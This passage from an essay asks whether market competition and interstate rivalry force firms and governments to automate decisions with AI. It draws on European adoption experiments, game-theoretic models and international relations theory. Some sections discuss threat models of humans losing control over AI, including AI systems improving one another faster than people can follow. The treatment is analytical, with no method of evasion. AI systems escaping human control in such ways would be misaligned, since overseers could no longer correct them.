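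Even then, not every insurer can say that its rivals left it no choice. The first to automate gave up 10 for 6 when no other insurer had automated. An insurer that automated after three others could have refused and earned 5.5, which is less than 6 but enough to stay in business, so it had a reason to follow them but was not forced to. Only the last insurer, which would have earned 4 by refusing, was forced to automate.

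Asking directors what they would have preferred does not help much. Like the five insurers, firms facing the temptation would say they had wanted everyone to hold back, since they all earn more that way. Unlike the insurers, their directors would have broken the arrangement to gain 0.039.

Directors may also care about more than profit, which can turn a temptation into an assurance problem. Suppose the board of one firm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model would give up that 0.039 to keep more of its staff, but the firm has to close if its profit falls by more than 0.01. While the other four firms automate 35% of their tasks, it can do the same and still gain 0.061. When they move to 63%, staying at 35% would cost it 0.017 and it would close. Its directors can truthfully say that they automated further because their rivals did, although doing so would have earned the firm more even before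 then. To judge such a firm, we need to know how close it was to closing and how much profit its directors had been willing to give up, which its published accounts will show only in part.

In Cohen's sense, only the companies in the niche are collectively unfree. The firms in the other two markets could all have held back together, even if none dared or wanted to do so alone. In an assurance problem, it may be enough for each firm to see that the others are keeping their underwriters, because then none wants to replace its own. Seeing this doesn't help when the problem is temptation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call promises between the firms in their model cheap talk, and think the firms need something that changes which choice is profitable, such as a tax on automation.

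Researchers can also distinguish a temptation of the kind in *The AI Layoff Trap* from an assurance problem by observing how managers respond to news about competitors. If managers face only the temptation, news that a competitor has adopted AI should leave their plans unchanged. If they have an assurance problem, the same news should lead some of them to adopt it too, and news that competitors are holding back should lead some to wait.

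## How far rivals' choices move firms in practice

Economists can test how managers respond to news about competitors by giving the news to a randomly chosen group of firms and withholding it from the rest. If the two groups then make plans that differ by more than chance can explain, the news caused the difference. Economists have run at least three such experiments on AI in Europe since 2024, each as part of a business survey.

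### Three experiments

For *Innovation without borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues added questions about AI to a quarterly survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission at the end of 2025. Executives at 3,316 firms in twelve euro area countries answered all the questions the experiment needed. More than half of these firms had fewer than 15 employees. Each executive first guessed what share of similar firms (those in the same country, sector and size class) had invested in AI by June 2025, then made the same guess for Germany, France and Italy. Interviewers read out the actual shares, taken from an earlier round of the survey, to 1,668 of the firms and gave the other 1,648 no information. Finally, all the executives said what share of similar firms they expected to invest in AI over the next twelve months, and how much of their own firm's investment would go to AI.

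Most executives had guessed too low, by 14 percentage points on average for firms in their own country. Those who were told the figures then expected 27.9% of similar domestic firms to invest in the coming year, compared with 23.6% in the other group. They also planned to put 10.13% of their own investment into AI, about a fifth more than the other group's 8.33%. Executives whose guesses were least accurate tended to change their expectations most, and Baumann and colleagues used this to estimate how expectations affect plans. Expecting one more domestic competitor in every hundred to invest raised the planned AI share of a firm's investment by 0.57 percentage points. Expectations about firms in Germany, France and Italy had no statistically significant effect.

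The news had a clearer effect on how much firms planned to spend on AI than on whether they planned to spend anything. About three quarters of the firms meant to invest in AI anyway, and the estimated effect on whether they invested at all was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The reaction also came mainly from firms that already used AI. Among the 1,005 firms that used none, the figure for their own country had no detectable effect on their plans or on their expectations about domestic competitors. We therefore can't tell what non-users, like the fifth insurer before it gave in, would do if they came to believe that their rivals were automating.

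Three of the same economists had already run a similar experiment in Italy, reported in *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025). About 3,080 firms answered their questions in the spring of 2025 as part of the Bank of Italy's survey of firms with at least 20 employees. Half of them learned what share of similar firms used AI, robots or both. These firms, too, had underestimated how advanced their competitors were, by almost 25 points on average. This information raised the share of competitors they expected to use such technology by 2027 from 19.3% to 27.4%.

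It also raised the share of firms that intended to use robots by 2027 from 37.6% to 44.3%. For AI, Cullen and colleagues found no clear effect. The share that intended to use predictive AI, which makes forecasts and classifications, rose by 2.1 percentage points, and the share that intended to use generative AI, which produces text or images, fell by 0.2 points. Either change could easily be due to chance, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of up to 7.4 points for predictive AI and 5.1 points for generative AI. Among the firms that had most underestimated their rivals, intended use of robots rose by 11.2 points, but even these firms hardly changed their plans for AI.

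Cullen and her co-authors suggest two reasons for the difference. About half the firms already intended to use AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. Most firms with AI were only trying it out, so matching a rival's AI may have seemed less urgent than matching a rival's robots. Another possible reason is that the figure combined the two technologies, and a manufacturer might well have taken it as news about robots.

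Firms in the Italian experiment said whether they would use AI at all, and the experiment found no clear effect on their answers. The later euro-area experiment also found no clear effect on a similar question. It did find a clear effect on the amount of planned spending, but the Italian experiment did not measure that, so the two results need not conflict.

Both experiments recorded plans, not purchases. A manager who has just heard that competitors are ahead may overstate their plans to sound up to date. Cullen and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, because it should have raised stated plans for AI as well as for robots. But even a manager who sincerely plans to buy may forget, find the costs higher than expected or fail to raise the money.

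The third experiment followed firms for longer. *Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2024) is a registered plan to survey about 6,000 German firms in June 2024. A third would hear about studies that had found large productivity gains from generative AI, a third would hear how many firms in their own industry used AI, and the rest would hear neither. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2025) reports that the information made firms more optimistic about what AI could do for productivity. A year later, firms were more likely to have adopted AI if the person who answered the survey had a lot of authority over decisions.

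### Fear of falling behind, or learning from rivals

A firm that hears its rivals are buying AI may conclude that it will lose customers unless it does the same. It may also conclude that AI works better than it had thought. Only the first conclusion puts the firm under competitive pressure, since a firm with no competitors could also reach the second.

Even a firm that faces only a temptation may respond to news of its rivals' choices, if it doesn't yet know what AI is worth to it and can learn this from those choices. This makes it harder to distinguish a temptation from an assurance problem by watching how firms respond.

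The model that Baumann and colleagues used to plan their experiment shows the difficulty. In a version with a single country, a firm's best level of investment is

k = (1 − λ)·E[ω] + λ·E[K]

Here E[ω] is the firm's estimate of how productive the technology is, E[K] is the investment it expects from other firms, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much their investment matters to it. News that rivals are investing can raise both E[ω] and E[K]. Suppose a firm hears such news, expects 2 units more investment from its rivals and invests 1 unit more itself. Its λ could be 0.5, with its view of the technology unchanged, or its λ could be zero, meaning rivals don't matter to it, and it has raised its estimate of the technology's productivity by 1. The European survey asked firms what they expected of their competitors, but not how productive they thought AI was.

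A λ above zero does not prove pressure either, because this also happens when a technology becomes more useful as more firms use it. For example, software for automated claims is more useful to a repair shop when other repair shops invest in it too, because insurers then have more reason to accept such claims. A shop that invests for this reason is responding to a benefit the other shops created.

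The weak response to foreign firms also doesn't show whether firms follow others because they fear falling behind or because they learn from others' choices. A Portuguese builder competes mostly with other Portuguese builders, so fear of falling behind should make it respond more to them than to builders in Germany. But Portuguese builders also work under the same laws and with similar customers, so the builder can learn more from their choices about whether AI would be profitable in its own business.

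Both teams therefore looked at market concentration, which is high where a few firms make most of the sales. Firms can learn from one another in any market, but pressure from rivals should be greater where sales are spread among many firms. In the euro area, the effect of expectations on plans was indeed almost twice as large in the less concentrated half of the markets. The steps behind that result make it less impressive:

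| Estimate for domestic competitors | Less concentrated markets | More concentrated markets |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the expected share of competitors investing, per point by which the firm had underestimated them | 0.171 | 0.331 |
| Rise in the firm's own planned AI share, per point by which it had underestimated them | 0.144 | 0.135 |
| Effect of expectations on plans | 0.803 | 0.418 |

The last row is roughly the second row divided by the first. The second row shows that the news changed firms' plans by nearly the same amount in both kinds of market. The effect in the last row is larger for less concentrated markets mainly because the news changed expectations less there, and dividing by a small and uncertain number gives an unreliable result. Baumann and colleagues warn about this and call the comparison suggestive. They also find a larger effect for firms with low sales (0.835) than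 for firms with high sales (0.430), but that comparison has the same weakness.

In Italy, by contrast, the effect on plans for robots was somewhat larger in more concentrated markets and among firms with high profit margins, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Cullen and colleagues conclude that learning must explain part of the effect, because firms respond even where competition is weak.

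The German experiment gave the two kinds of news to separate groups, which helps separate their effects. Menkhoff found that firms without AI became more optimistic about their own business when they heard how many others in their industry used it. Firms that felt they were falling behind would more likely have become pessimistic. Many of these firms probably took the news as a sign that a useful tool was still available to them. The increase in adoption a year later also came from learning, as firms changed their beliefs about what AI can do.

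But firms that already used AI responded to the same news by cutting their prices. This looks much more like competition and resembles what the first insurer did. If firms with AI cut prices whenever they hear that others have it too, firms without it come under more pressure, even if they have not heard the news themselves.

Asking firms why they use AI has not so far shown how much their rivals influence them. In the European survey, firms chose their two main reasons from a list that had no option about keeping up with competitors. They most often chose improving their core processes (28%), followed by improving other processes (25%), and 12% chose lowering staff costs.

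Another approach is to compare industries under different rules. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Firms used less AI where regulation restricted competition among their important suppliers, such as energy, telecommunications and business services companies. One explanation they give is that such rules make AI more expensive to use, for example by raising the price of electricity. Another is that suppliers protected from competition have less reason to adopt AI. Only the second involves competitive pressure, and this kind of comparison cannot show how much each contributes.

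These studies give good evidence that firms respond to what their rivals do, but only weak evidence that they respond out of fear. The responses also fall far short of handing control to AI. In the European surveys, AI includes chatbots, image recognition and software that automates office routines, and a firm that spends somewhat more of its budget on these may still leave every important decision to people. None of the three experiments measured which decisions firms had handed to AI.

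Firms' wrong guesses about their rivals also matter, because Olsaretti's test of whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's actual reason for acting. The European firms thought that about 16% of similar domestic firms had invested in AI, when the actual share was closer to 28%. A firm can lose customers to rivals whose AI it doesn't know about, but that AI can't be its reason for buying its own. Both teams recommend that governments publicise how many firms use AI, so that others adopt it sooner. In an assurance problem, the same publicity could lead firms to stop holding back if they had done so only because they thought their rivals were holding back too.

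### How firms without AI are doing

*Gradual Disempowerment* did not settle how much a firm loses by resisting automation, and none of the three experiments measured what happened to firms that ignored the news. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 do show how many firms use little or no AI.

Many firms still use little or no AI. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* (Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues) reports that about 30% of firms used no AI at the end of 2025 and only 7% used it significantly. American official statistics use a narrower definition, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that only 18% of American firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Of those, 57% used it in three functions or fewer. Large firms are well ahead of small ones. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and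 colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 American executives, found that more than half of the firms had invested in AI, although many smaller ones were only beginning.

So at the start of 2026 most American firms could still do business without AI. This doesn't prove that refusing it is safe, because a survey of existing firms leaves out those that have already closed. And few of the firms without AI are refusing it as the insurers' directors wanted to. In the euro area, firms that use little or no AI most often cite a lack of skills, followed by worries about privacy and ethics and by software that doesn't fit their existing systems. Very small firms are more likely than others to say AI would be no use to them.

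These reasons make it hard to judge from how such firms are doing how much a firm loses by holding back from AI. A builder who has no use for AI loses nothing by doing without it, so including him makes restraint look less harmful than it would be for an insurer. A badly run firm may lack both the skills to use AI and the ability to keep its customers, so including it makes restraint look more harmful than it is.

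Ferrando and colleagues found no statistically significant overall difference in productivity between firms that use AI and firms that don't. The exception was information technology and research, where firms with AI were more likely to report that their productivity was rising. Firms that use AI heavily expect faster sales growth than firms without it, and expect to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more over the following year. Nothing in the firms' answers suggests that heavy users of AI in the euro area planned to take customers from rivals by charging less, as the first insurer did.

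In two estimates from *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), the large American companies with the most advanced use of AI had the highest profit margins, but the estimates differ on whether cautious adopters did better than companies with hardly any AI. The paper scores companies from 1, for little or no AI, to 5, for the most advanced use, and compares their margins between 2016 and 2025. In one estimate, companies outside the technology sector that scored 2 or 3 had margins two to three percentage points below those that scored 1, while companies that scored 5 were 12.6 points above them. In the other, companies that scored 2 to 4 were three to four points above those that scored 1, though only those at level 3 were clearly ahead, and companies that scored 5 were about five points above. The paper notes that the companies that expect to gain most from AI may be the ones that adopt it most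 aggressively.

Waiting can have advantages. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied American manufacturers using data from 2017 and 2021, before generative AI was widely available. Factories that introduced AI became less productive at first, as unfinished goods piled up and firms reorganised their work. Early adopters that got through this period later grew faster on average, and young firms coped better than old ones. For an older manufacturer with little money in reserve, adopting AI early may have been riskier than waiting.

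Studies of growth are more favourable to AI. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 American firms to their staff records. Firms that spent the most on AI later increased employment by roughly 10%, while those that spent little saw no significant change. In the National Center for the Middle Market's *AI Adoption in the Middle Market Isn't About Experimentation*, 87% of 854 medium-sized firms with AI said their revenue had grown over the past year. Firms without AI were less likely to say so, though there were only 151 of them. *AI Trade and Firm Dynamics* also links AI to higher sales, with smaller firms gaining more in their home market and larger ones more abroad.

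But firms with AI can grow without taking business from firms without it, and a firm that is already growing has more money to spend on AI. The fifth insurer's chairman would have to show that his sales fell because his rivals had automated. None of these studies measures that effect, which would require comparing firms without AI whose rivals adopted it with similar firms whose rivals did not, and following both groups long enough to see which firms close.

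Most executives do not seem to expect dramatic changes soon. In Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), *Firm Data on AI*, executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% on average, and reduce employment by 0.7%. These changes are small compared with the fifth insurer's loss of a third of its customers. But the changes could be much larger than average in a few industries, and executives may be wrong about a technology that is improving quickly.

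The evidence so far does not support a general claim that firms must automate or fail, though this may be true in particular trades. A firm that makes the claim should be able to point to lost orders, or to comparable firms that kept people in charge and closed.

### Freelancers and clients

Self-employed people usually have smaller reserves than companies, so they may feel the pressure sooner. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), based on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh who find work through online platforms, describes an "adoption bind" in which each freelancer starts using AI to avoid being replaced by it. The freelancers who used AI became more productive, but they had to pay for it themselves, and clients could use its existence against them, for example by claiming during a negotiation that AI could do the task.

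Such a claim can lower the price of a task even if AI would do it badly, because the client only has to believe that AI could do it. Unlike the insurers' rivals, a client who mentions AI to get a lower price wants something from the freelancer, and Hale would have recognised the threat to take the work elsewhere. On Nozick's account, the client's proposal could still be an ordinary offer, since the freelancer had no right to the job.

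None of the freelancers said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. If each freelancer's use of AI lowered what clients will pay the others, the bind would get worse as more of them adopted it, as in an assurance problem. The author calls the bind a proposition to test, not a measured effect, and suggests asking clients whether claims about AI lower their offers.

### Companies that develop AI

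The firms in these surveys mostly buy AI from others. The few companies that build the most capable models compete more directly, because a customer can often replace one model with another. An experiment like the European one would not work well on them, because there are too few to divide into groups and they already follow one another's releases closely. Evidence about these companies has to come from what they do and the commitments they publish.

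A pause in training is evidence of how much competition constrains a developer only if we know how long the pause lasted and what rivals did in the meantime. If a developer pauses briefly while its rivals continue, and keeps its customers, competition left it free to pause for that long. It may not be free to pause for a year, because by then its rivals would have released better models. If the rivals pause too, we can't infer what the developer would have lost by stopping alone.

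A developer can also adopt a safety policy that lets it relax its safeguards once a competitor has released an equally dangerous model without them. The policy presents the developer's position as an assurance problem, in which it will hold back as long as the others do. This is easier to believe if the developer has kept burdensome safeguards while its rivals had comparable ones, and if someone outside the company decides when the condition has been met. Otherwise, a company that wants to drop its safeguards even if its rivals keep theirs could publish the same policy and use a rival's release as its excuse.

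## Whether international rivalry forces states to automate

An insurer that loses its customers may have to close, but the courts and police still protect its directors' homes and their right to vote. A state that loses a war has no higher authority to protect it. Rivalry between states might therefore leave governments much less choice than competition leaves firms, and officials who want to give AI more military work often say that it does.

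### Self-help among states

Structural realism, the theory founded by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, gives the strongest support to the claim that international rivalry forces states to automate. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Waltz explains what states do mainly by two features of the international system: no government stands above them, and some are much more powerful than others. Each state has to rely on its own means, which Waltz calls self-help, and those that do so less effectively than others will suffer. Fear of this leads governments to balance against strong rivals and to copy their successful methods, especially military ones. The theory doesn't assume that states are greedy or that all of them are rational.

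Waltz took this idea from the economics of markets, which is why it resembles the case of the five insurers. But he also noticed that many firms die and few states do. He said he would bet on countries, perhaps even Uganda, rather than large companies to still exist in a hundred years. This weakens the comparison on the point that matters most here, because a government that keeps people in charge for longer than its rivals do may lose influence without coming close to extinction.

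In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz acknowledged a limit to his theory: "Structures shape and shove; they do not determine the actions of states." He had expected NATO, the Western military alliance, to dwindle once the Soviet threat was gone, but it expanded because the United States wanted it to. He concluded that a state stronger than any other can choose whether to give in to structural pressure, with little to fear in the short run. He thought domestic politics explained much of the American decision. President Clinton promoted expansion in cities with many voters of East European descent, and arms manufacturers lobbied for the new market.

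The European members behaved more as the theory predicts. In July 1990, as the Soviet threat receded, the major ones announced large cuts in their forces without waiting for the alliance's plans. If a government cuts its forces as soon as a rival weakens, it probably kept them because of the rival. By the same test, a government that keeps handing decisions to AI after its rival has slowed down must have some other reason. And if Waltz is right about the strongest state, the country that leads in AI has the weakest excuse, because it is best able to resist the pressure.

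### The security dilemma

States can be under this pressure even if none of them wants to conquer anyone. John Herz called this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a common authority have reason to fear that others will attack or subjugate them. Each gathers power to protect itself, which makes the others less secure and "compels" them, in Herz's word, to prepare for the worst. None ever feels entirely safe, so the process has no natural end.

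The security dilemma does not lead to constant war, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, looked for the conditions that make it better or worse. A householder can put bars on her windows without threatening anyone, but states seldom have such harmless precautions. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also cut off other countries' trade.

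A state that can survive wrongly trusting a rival can wait to see what the rival does, and need not arm at the first ambiguous sign. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could take a relaxed view of small conflicts on the Continent because it was an island with stable politics. But Austria had strong neighbours on several sides and would have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor had shown its intentions.

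Jervis then asks when one state can become safer without making others less safe. This depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, which he divides into two questions. Must a state spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar that a rival spends on attacking forces? And with the forces that both sides already have, is it better to strike first or to absorb the other's blow? It also depends on whether weapons for attack look different from weapons for defence. He combines the two variables into four situations:

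| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacking and defensive forces look alike** | The most dangerous case: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often both be fairly safe |
| **They look different** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression may succeed | The safest case: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

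Leaders' beliefs about these conditions matter as well as the facts. Before the First World War, most leaders thought attackers had a great advantage, so they hurried to mobilise when a crisis came. They learned from trenches and machine guns that they had been wrong.

It is hard for a state to tell from the outside what a rival's military AI is for, or whether people control it. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show whether software will be used to route a supply convoy or an invasion. A drone that waits for a person's approval can also start firing without it after a software update that no outsider can observe. So a state that keeps people in charge will find it hard to prove this to a suspicious rival.

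Whether AI favours attack or defence depends on how it is used. Software that helps a ship shoot down incoming missiles favours defence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expects attackers to have the advantage against power grids and waterworks, whose operators may leave known software flaws unfixed for years. It also warns that AI could reveal the positions of nuclear submarines and mobile missile launchers, which can survive a first strike only while they stay hidden. Jervis thought nuclear rivals would be safest if both relied on missile submarines, which do not threaten each other. He named effective submarine hunting as the development that would make even this arrangement unstable, though in 1978 he considered it unlikely. AI that could reliably find submarines would move the nuclear powers from the safest of his four situations to one in which aggression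 may succeed.

This explains why states buy weapons, but a state can buy better weapons and still leave the decisions to people. The need for speed can push it to automate those decisions too. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, a government that waits for a person to decide may lose its forces in the meantime. If its forces can survive an attack and still respond, people have time to think. Jervis's theory therefore implies that the pressure to automate will be greatest where forces are vulnerable, and that a government could relieve some of that pressure by protecting its missiles.

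The Soviet Union considered fully automating nuclear retaliation but decided against it, even though its survival seemed to be at stake. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners feared that an American strike would kill the country's leaders before they could respond, and they saw advantages in a fully automatic system. The system they built, called Perimeter, left the last decision to a few officers in a deep bunker.

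### Dependence and the risk of losing control

Dan Hendrycks wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. Their account of how companies gradually lose control largely follows Hendrycks's earlier one. They stress that once machines set the pace, only more machines can keep up, and that switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as shutting down a power grid.

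Hendrycks and colleagues argue that removing AI from the armed forces would leave a country outmatched, "effectively forcing governments to rely on automated defense systems". This is a plausible account of how dependence grows, but like the argument about firms, it contains no estimate of how far or how soon a more cautious military would fall behind.

Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a much faster way to lose control, in which AI systems do AI research on their own and improve one another more quickly than people can follow. A state that won the race to build such systems might dominate all others. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control. The physicist Arthur Compton, by contrast, would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the first atomic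 bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. If three powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 27%. One such failure could endanger everyone, so racing does not protect a state from its rivals' accidents.

A simple model shows how this risk affects the claim that rivals leave a state no choice. Suppose two states can each hold back or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work. Winning is worth 100 to a state, coming second 40, and joint restraint 80. If both race and neither loses control of its AI, each is equally likely to win, so each gets 70 on average. Each state that races has an independent chance r of losing control, in which case both states get 0. A state can therefore expect 100(1 − r) if it races while the other holds back, 70(1 − r)² if both race, and 40(1 − r) if it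 holds back while the other races.

| Risk r for each racing state | Best choice if the rival holds back | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race (90 against 80) | Race (57 against 36) |
| 30% | Hold back (80 against 70) | Race (34 against 28) |
| 50% | Hold back (80 against 50) | Hold back (20 against 17.5) |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the incentive to race depends on the risk. At a risk of 10%, each state would race whatever the other did, so neither can truthfully blame its rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the temptation to automate in *The AI Layoff Trap*. At 30%, each state would race only if the other did, which is an assurance problem like that of the five insurers. Jervis illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters would all rather share a stag but chase rabbits because they fear the others will. The rival's racing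 changes a state's best choice only when the risk is between 20% and about 43%. Above that range, racing is a mistake even for a state whose rival races.

The limits depend on how bad a state thinks defeat would be. If coming second is worth only 10 instead of 40, a state whose rival is racing does better to race too, at any risk up to about 82%. Much of the pressure to take such risks therefore comes from what officials think defeat would mean.

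In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) describes the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that is autonomous, broadly capable and at least as intelligent as humans. He argues that the race can end in four ways: agreement or outside force stops it, one side wins and prevents the others from continuing, the rivals destroy one another's capacity to race, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks that as long as one side is committed to racing, the others feel unable to stop. He extends the argument to companies, political parties and individuals, all of whom he says will cede control to AI "because they cannot afford not to". He imagines generals who constantly defer to AI, or put it in charge, because they fear giving the enemy a decisive advantage.

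But Aguirre mentions in a footnote that the rivals may escape by realising they are in a suicide race that nobody can win. He thinks this happened near the end of the Cold War, when the American and Soviet governments realised that a nuclear attack would be disastrous for the attacker even if nobody struck back. In the model, that is a move from the first row of the table to the last. So the compulsion he describes depends partly on the participants' belief that the race can be won, which is false if he is right about the danger. The pressure on European leaders in 1914 also came largely from a mistake.

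Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would fail because armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger it, such as hacking, and because nobody could verify that the others had stopped. They expect the threat of sabotage, rather than voluntary restraint, to deter states. A state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disrupt the project, at first with covert cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by striking its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to announce how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres.

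In this scheme one state does threaten another, but only to stop a dramatic bid for superintelligence. The same strategy advises states to adopt AI weapons and to integrate AI carefully into command and control, so it does little to limit the slow growth of dependence on AI. States are unlikely to bomb a rival's data centres over gradual changes, such as supply officers no longer checking the orders that AI systems generate.

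### Whether rivals have to be enemies

Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, denies that the absence of a world government forces states into power politics. He regards self-help as an institution that states created, and maintain, by treating each other as enemies. British missiles meant something different to Americans than Soviet missiles did, although either could have destroyed American cities. Wendt argues that realists assume states have already learned to be selfish (quoted in *An Ontological Review of Wendt’s ‘Anarchy Is What States Make of It’*, E-International Relations). If states learned selfishness from one another, they may be able to unlearn it, and he took Mikhail Gorbachev's policy towards the West as a sign that they could.

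The rivalry over AI partly supports his view. American officials who say they must hurry because of China do not say the same about France, which also has nuclear weapons and AI companies. France is much less powerful than China, as a realist would point out, but Americans would hardly worry about an equally powerful France.

In *Anarchy is what states make of it*, a realist reply that borrows Wendt's title, Fiammenghi calls Wendt's slogan true only in a trivial sense. If every state were peaceful and knew the others were too, none would have to compete. But no government can bring this about alone, and governments cannot read one another's intentions. Those intentions can also change for domestic reasons, which E-International Relations accuses Wendt of neglecting. Jervis adds that even leaders who want only to keep what they have cannot bind their successors. Wendt's argument is therefore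 more useful for thinking about the next thirty years than for setting a defence budget this week.

Other critics accept that rivalry can put pressure on states but doubt that the pressure is as strong as officials claim. Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who studies military technology, argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that there is no AI arms race. He has since put AI at barely 1% of the American defence budget, and thinks the United States and China are competing over how well their organisations adopt it. He still thinks this competition could speed up warfare and erode human control, and that the mere impression of a race could lead each side to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. A weapon that fails in battle is no use against China, so a government that skimps on testing because it believes it is in a race is reacting more to its own alarm than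 to pressure from the rivalry.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a similar complaint about civilian law. Abiri argues that policymakers in many countries have come to believe they can gain security by dismantling safety oversight, because oversight might slow them down while a rival pulls ahead. Abiri accepts that AI raises real problems of national security, but thinks they call for stronger regulation. Even if Chinese progress forced the United States to build more capable models, it would not follow that American companies must test them less.

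It is also unclear how much a state would lose by coming second. The papers in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) consider whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly make destructive abilities available to many more people. If it mainly spread destructive abilities, beating China would do little to protect Americans, because the new dangers would come from elsewhere.

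### What the United States and China have said and done

In 1903 a British army memorandum, which Jervis quotes, considered whether Britain should build a railway towards the Persian-Afghan border. If Britain built one and Russia did not, Britain would gain a defensive advantage. If both built one, they would waste a good deal of money and be no better off. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis points out that it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build, and that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

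Some American politicians have reasoned about AI in the same way. Lawfare quotes Vice President JD Vance's worry that if the United States paused to work on safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (AI under Chinese control). His comparison leaves out a pause by both countries. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in May 2025, he said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, and argued against burdening developers. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the armed forces to build AI into many of their systems. He argued that speed would win the race, and that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (the risks that AI systems will not do what people want).

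The Chinese government says similar things about the United States. In its 2019 defence white paper, it accused the Americans of pursuing absolute military superiority, predicted warfare based on intelligent machines, and admitted that China's forces lagged far behind the world's best. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it called on countries to keep weapons under human control and not to seek absolute military advantage, though a country that is behind gives up little by asking for this.

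Statements like these could reflect real pressure or serve as an excuse. A government that automates only because of its rival should be able to say what the rival would have to do for it to slow down. Vance, Cruz and Hegseth name no such condition in the remarks that Lawfare quotes. Companies also use the rival as an argument. Aguirre notes that Meta has said America must keep its lead in AI by releasing its most powerful models openly, which makes them available to China.

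The two governments have taken a different approach to nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France declared that people would remain in control of their nuclear decisions, without waiting for China or Russia to do the same. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Peru the need to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Their commitment is only a statement, with no inspections, and it does not cover the systems a president relies on to know whether an attack is under way. A leader who has six minutes to decide and only a machine's assessment to go on may have little real control.

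The statement also required little trust, because each government has good reason to keep people in charge whatever the other does. Neither would gain from a war that began with a software fault. Still, the statement counts against the idea that states must automate wherever a machine would be faster. The threat of destruction is greatest in nuclear war, so if fear for survival always forced states to hand over decisions, they should have started with the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jervis's theory explains why they have not. Both countries have nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, so a delay of some minutes need not be fatal.

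Commitments to human control are weaker for conventional weapons, where delay can lose a battle. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each target. If the pressure from rivals is real, we should expect to see it first in air defence, cyberwarfare and drone swarms, where the side that waits for a person to decide may act too late.

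### Conquest and the missing coercer

On most accounts, the fifth insurer's rivals did not coerce it, partly because it had no right to its customers. A people does have a right not to be invaded, so anyone who threatens to invade it threatens to wrong it. A threat of conquest therefore meets the part of Wertheimer's test that the threat of lost profit did not.

Whether a threat coerces a state into automating still depends on what the threat is meant to achieve. Suppose a large state tells a small neighbour to give up a port or face invasion. The neighbour has far fewer soldiers, so it lets an AI system command its drones, and it keeps the port. The large state tried to coerce its neighbour into giving up the port, but it did not want the drones automated and would have preferred to face slower human commanders. Similarly, if a shopkeeper hires guards because a gang demands money from him,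 the gang is to blame for the expense, but it did not coerce him into hiring guards, because it did not want him to have them. Even so, the neighbour has an excuse that the insurer lacks, because it is defending itself against a wrongdoer.

In a pure security dilemma, neither state has made a demand. Both want only to be safe, and each fears what the other might do later. Jervis still wrote that the British navy was "an important instrument of coercion" before the First World War, whether Britain intended this or not. His description doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, which require an aim and a threat. Pettit's idea of domination fits the case better. A state with overwhelming AI forces could interfere with its neighbours at will, and would know that it could, even if it left them in peace. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a state with a monopoly of power in this way, with the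 fate of its rivals "subject to its will". None of the five insurers could gain such power over the others by charging lower premiums.

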